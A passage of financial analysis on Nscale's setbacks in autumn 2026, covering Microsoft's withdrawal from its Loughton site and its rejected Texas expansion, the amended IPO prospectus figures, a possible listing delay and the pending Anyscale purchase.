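On 18 October 2026, a month after Nscale filed its prospectus, The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had ended its agreement to rent GPUs at Loughton, Nscale's first British site. In early November the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had also turned down a much larger expansion in Texas. By early December Nscale still hadn't listed its shares, and it doesn't appear to have completed its purchase of Anyscale.

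Nscale lost only a small part of its signed contracts that autumn, but it lost more of the business it had hoped to sign next. The $35 billion valuation depended on that future business.

### No power for Loughton

Wheatley (2026), citing The Telegraph, writes in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that British grid officials had told Nscale they couldn't supply enough power to Loughton until the 2030s. Nscale had planned to install 23,040 GPUs there by early 2027, using 50 megawatts at first and perhaps 90 later. Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in the UK and Ireland, linked the decision to Nscale's trouble securing a steady power supply, according to 金融界's *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026).

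Loughton was a small part of Nscale's order book, although Wheatley calls the withdrawal a "massive setback". Loughton's GPUs were about 12% of those Microsoft had ordered by October 2025, and 5% of the 461,000 that Nscale counted as running or contracted. At the price Microsoft agreed for its first GPUs at Narvik, about $119,000 each over the life of the contract, Loughton would have brought in roughly $2.7 billion, less than 3% of Nscale's total contract value.

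The reason for the withdrawal should worry investors more than its size. Nscale asks them to pay extra for a company that controls its own power and buildings, but at Loughton it owned the site and couldn't get the electricity. The withdrawal is only weak evidence that Microsoft wanted fewer GPUs, since no customer can use a data center without power.

Nscale told The Telegraph that its relationship with Microsoft was "strong and long-term" and that it was looking for other ways to power Loughton. It could try gas generators, as it plans to use at Monarch in rural West Virginia. Loughton would need about 25 of the two-megawatt generators planned for Monarch to supply 50 megawatts, plus spares. But Loughton is on the edge of London, where neighbors and planners are likely to object more than in rural West Virginia.

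Wheatley also mentions reports of cooling leaks, regulatory trouble and a fire at a Norwegian site. He writes that Nscale's other projects for Microsoft were still believed to be on track.

### The Texas expansion

Microsoft had rejected an option to more than double its existing contract at a Texas site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft rejects multibillion-dollar AI deal with UK’s Nscale, FT reports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026) puts the expansion at 700 megawatts.

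金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)放弃Nscale数百亿美元潜在扩容订单* (2026) cites press reports that the expansion could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars. In the same article, an unnamed person familiar with the matter said Microsoft had made the decision months earlier, before Nscale filed its prospectus in September, and that the existing Texas contract was unaffected. At the price per megawatt that Anthropic agreed to pay at Monarch, 700 megawatts would be worth about $68 billion over six years, compared with $51 billion for all of Nscale's contracts in early August.

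It isn't clear that Microsoft ever had a formal option. Nscale said in its October 2025 announcement that Microsoft had one, then withdrew the sentence as incorrect in November 2026. Whether the option existed matters little for future revenue, since Microsoft isn't taking the capacity either way, but it matters more to investors who relied on the announcement to estimate how fast Nscale could grow.

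An option normally favors the customer. Microsoft would have been free to take or decline the capacity, while Nscale had to keep the power available. Once Microsoft declined, Nscale could offer the power to someone else, and it may already have done so. The robot maker Figure plans to use up to 100,000 GPUs at Barstow, in Ward County, which is the county named in Nscale's loan for its Texas campus. At 3.1 kilowatts each, 100,000 GPUs would need about 310 megawatts, nearly half of what Microsoft turned down, but Figure is a much riskier tenant than Microsoft.

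Microsoft withdrew from Monarch over the summer during a review of its data center plans, according to a Semafor report cited by The Next Web (2026). The Texas decision came at roughly the same time and could have resulted from the same review. If so, Microsoft was probably limiting its future commitments generally, and Nscale was one of the suppliers affected.

| Capacity | Microsoft's commitment | What happened | Signed revenue lost |
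|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch, 1,350 megawatts | Non-binding letter of intent | Microsoft withdrew; Anthropic took about 460 megawatts | None |
| Texas expansion, 700 megawatts | An option at most | Microsoft declined it | None |
| Loughton, 50 megawatts | An agreement to rent GPUs | Microsoft ended it | Roughly $2.7 billion |
| Existing orders in Texas, Norway and Portugal | Signed contracts | Still in force | None |

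Losing a large contract for capacity that Nscale could deliver would be more serious, because Nscale might then owe money on chips with nobody to rent them. No such cancellation was publicly known by early December. According to 金融界, Microsoft's contracts from September 2025 to April 2026 run as late as December 2033, so Nscale has years of income from them if it delivers on time.

But Microsoft turned down about 2,050 megawatts that it had never firmly ordered, about 40 times the capacity it gave up at Loughton. Take-or-pay terms don't require a customer to order more. Nscale needs new contracts to justify its price, so it depends on further orders from Microsoft in a way that the contract total doesn't show.

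### Whether smaller customers could have filled the gap

Nscale couldn't have filled Loughton in 2027 with customers of any size, because the site had no power. Even with power, filling it would have taken about 250 customers like the one in the earlier example, each renting 91 GPUs around the clock. Nscale would have needed a very fast start to find that many through Anyscale by then, and in October it didn't yet own Anyscale.

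Small customers could allow Nscale to earn some revenue from a site like Loughton while it waits for grid power. If Nscale could find 5 megawatts there, it could run about 2,300 GPUs, enough for 25 of these customers. Microsoft would probably not want so few chips, but they might suit a British hospital whose scans have to stay in the country.

The Texas capacity would be even harder to fill with small customers. The 700 megawatts would run about 226,000 Rubin GPUs, so filling it would take nearly 2,500 such customers. Nscale had more time there because the expansion wasn't due until late 2027, but even CoreWeave, a much larger business, still gets nearly all its revenue from committed contracts. Figure's order alone is equal to those of about 1,100 small customers. A company that loses a tenant as big as Microsoft will look for another big one first, whatever software it owns.

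### The November prospectus

Nscale filed an amended prospectus on 12 November, estimating revenue of $307.5 million and a net loss of $1.69 billion. Both figures cover the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026), but 金融界 mistakenly reported them as third-quarter figures.

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Nine months |
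|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $140.6 million | $166.9 million | $307.5 million |
| Net loss | $1,020.1 million | $671.8 million | $1,691.9 million |

Nscale therefore had more revenue in the third quarter than in the first half. To reach Goldman Sachs's forecast of $1.5 billion for 2026, it would need about $1.2 billion in the fourth quarter, seven times its third-quarter revenue. The nine-month figures are preliminary, and Nscale's auditor, KPMG, hasn't reviewed them.

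About half of Nscale's net loss came from outside its operations. Its operating loss, which excludes financing items and tax, was $837.5 million, according to EconoTimes, which leaves $854 million of the net loss to explain. Interest can explain only a little of this, because Nscale had hardly any debt until July. Even if it had owed $5.5 billion for the whole third quarter at 10% a year, the interest would have been under $140 million.

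Most of the other roughly $700 million was probably revaluation, but EconoTimes doesn't give a breakdown. Suppose a company sells an investor $100 million of notes that convert into ten million shares. If the shares rise from $10 to $15, the company owes the investor shares worth $150 million. Accounting rules may then require it to record a $50 million loss, although it has paid no cash. Nscale had a similar gap in the first nine months of 2025, when its net loss was $366 million larger than its operating loss even though it owed very little.

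If this explanation is right, a fall in the value of Nscale's shares could improve its reported results. The operating loss is the better guide to the business, and it is large, at 2.7 times revenue.

Nscale's debt had risen from $137 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September, when it had $3.6 billion in cash. Dina quotes the prospectus's warning: "We will require additional capital to fund our business". Most growing companies include a similar warning. It is more telling that Nscale said in November it would need more money in 2027, after earlier saying its resources would last at least 12 months, as 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年* (2026) reported in December.

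Nscale had 50,000 GPUs running at seven sites, up from 25,000 at five sites at the end of August, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). Over the same period, the value of its active contracts rose from $2.6 billion to $6.4 billion. If Nscale keeps adding 25,000 GPUs every two and a half months, it will need until 2030 to install the other 411,000. It therefore has to speed up a great deal, though large sites tend to bring many GPUs online at once.

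### Customer shares after Loughton

Total contract value rose by $2.4 billion to $105.8 billion between the end of August and 12 November, despite the loss of Loughton. The number of GPUs running and contracted stayed at 461,000. Nscale may have replaced Loughton with new orders, or it may already have left the site out of the August total.

If the August total included Loughton, Microsoft's contracts fell from $43.8 billion to about $41 billion. Microsoft and Anthropic would then make up 81% of the new total, down from 85%. More than half of that drop would come from Microsoft ordering less, which doesn't make Nscale any safer.

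New orders don't necessarily help either. If Anthropic placed a second order as large as its first, Nscale's contracts would be worth about $150 billion, and Anthropic would account for 59% of them. Nscale would have more work and a better chance of justifying a high valuation, but it would depend more on one young company and have another huge building to finance.

The share of Nscale's revenue from its largest customer had already fallen from 73% in 2025 to 52% in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports. The other customers therefore paid about $67 million in those six months, compared with roughly $9 million in all of 2025. Nscale attributes much of its revenue growth to new GPUs in Portugal and Norway, so some of that $67 million probably came from other large tenants.

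The largest customer's share fell before Nscale agreed to buy Anyscale, so Anyscale played no part in the fall. If Anyscale had added $20 million to first-half revenue, as in the earlier example, the share would have fallen a little further, to about 46%.

### The listing slips

On 10 November The Telegraph reported that Nscale was considering delaying its listing until 2027. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). Two days later Nscale filed the amended prospectus, still without a price or a number of shares. A company planning to wait might well do the same, to keep its paperwork current in case the market improved.

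The delay looked much more likely by December. 东方财富网 relays a 3 December report in which unnamed sources said Nscale was now considering listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March. They added that the date could still change and might even move forward. As of early December, Nscale had not confirmed a date.

According to the same report, Nscale's managers wanted a valuation above $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. Shares of CoreWeave and Nebius had fallen sharply in November, so investors had become more cautious about GPU clouds.

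The investors' range was still 10% to 30% above Nscale's March valuation. But if Nscale is paying for Anyscale in new shares, adding the reported $1.65 billion to the March valuation gives about $16.3 billion. In that case, an investor who valued Nscale at $16 billion was either paying nothing extra for the Anthropic contract or thought the rest of the company had lost value since March.

That caution is reasonable. The Next Web reports that Nscale told investors in September it could bring in about $18.1 billion in annual revenue and $13.6 billion in adjusted earnings. Adjusted earnings usually leave out depreciation and interest, two of a GPU cloud's largest costs. With the 20% margin assumed earlier, Nscale would earn about $21 billion from its signed contracts. A buyer at $17.5 billion would have little cushion if construction ran late.

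A low price would also greatly reduce the current owners' share of Nscale. The table assumes that Nscale sells $3 billion of new shares, that the valuation is measured before that sale, and that the convertible notes convert at a 15% discount.

| Valuation | Part of the company sold for $3 billion | Noteholders' shares, compared with the valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 9% | 13% |
| $17.5 billion | 15% | 23% |

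Nscale therefore has a good reason to wait for a better price, especially if more sites open over the winter. By March it would normally also have to show investors audited accounts for 2026 in place of the preliminary figures.

Delaying the listing would leave the convertible notes as debt for longer. A listing would also make it easier for Nscale to borrow, according to the sources cited by 东方财富网, and it still has to raise the $30 billion or more for Anthropic's building. Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale doesn't raise that money or if the site opens late. Nscale would probably find its shares much harder to sell without that contract, so it can't safely postpone the listing for long unless it finds the money elsewhere.

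Nvidia is the most obvious investor for Nscale to turn to, but its support has become less certain. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day Nscale filed the amendment. Dina cites a report by The Information that venture investors and founders expect Nvidia to make fewer deals after his departure, and that Nscale is among the companies relying on it to keep investing.

Nvidia had already agreed to invest a further $1 billion in notes or non-voting shares. Nscale expected to complete that sale around 16 November, according to EconoTimes, but there is no confirmation that the money arrived. The $1 billion would add more than a quarter to the cash Nscale held at the end of September but cover only a thirtieth of the cost of Anthropic's building.

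### Anyscale in the meantime

Verdict reported that the Anyscale purchase was due to close in the second half of 2026, but neither company appears to have announced completion by early December. A few weeks of that period remained, and deals that run somewhat past their expected date usually still close.

It is also unconfirmed whether regulators have cleared the purchase, the companies have released a joint product, any Anyscale customer has moved to Nscale's machines, or important engineers have left. Little integration was possible in any case, because Nscale can't direct Anyscale's engineers or merge the sales teams until the sale closes.

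Nscale's shortage of money could slow integration after the sale too. Justin Osofsky, its chief operating officer, has slowed hiring until the listing is complete, according to 东方财富网. This needn't affect the roughly 200 people who would arrive with Anyscale. But Nscale may be slow to replace any who leave, and it will need engineers from both companies to build a version of the platform for its own racks.

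The lower valuation need not deter Anyscale's owners. If Nscale is paying entirely in shares, their stake of about 10% would be worth $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion at the investors' valuation range, before the notes convert, which is close to the reported price. But that is less than the $3.5 billion the stake would be worth at a $35 billion valuation, and they would have to wait longer to sell.

New investors in Nscale know even less about Anyscale's business than Anyscale's owners know about Nscale's. BTW Media points out that Anyscale hasn't disclosed how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers. Anyscale may therefore depend on a few customers, although Nscale is buying it partly because it has many. If the sale closes before a March listing, Nscale's next prospectus could be the first public document to give Anyscale's revenue in dollars.
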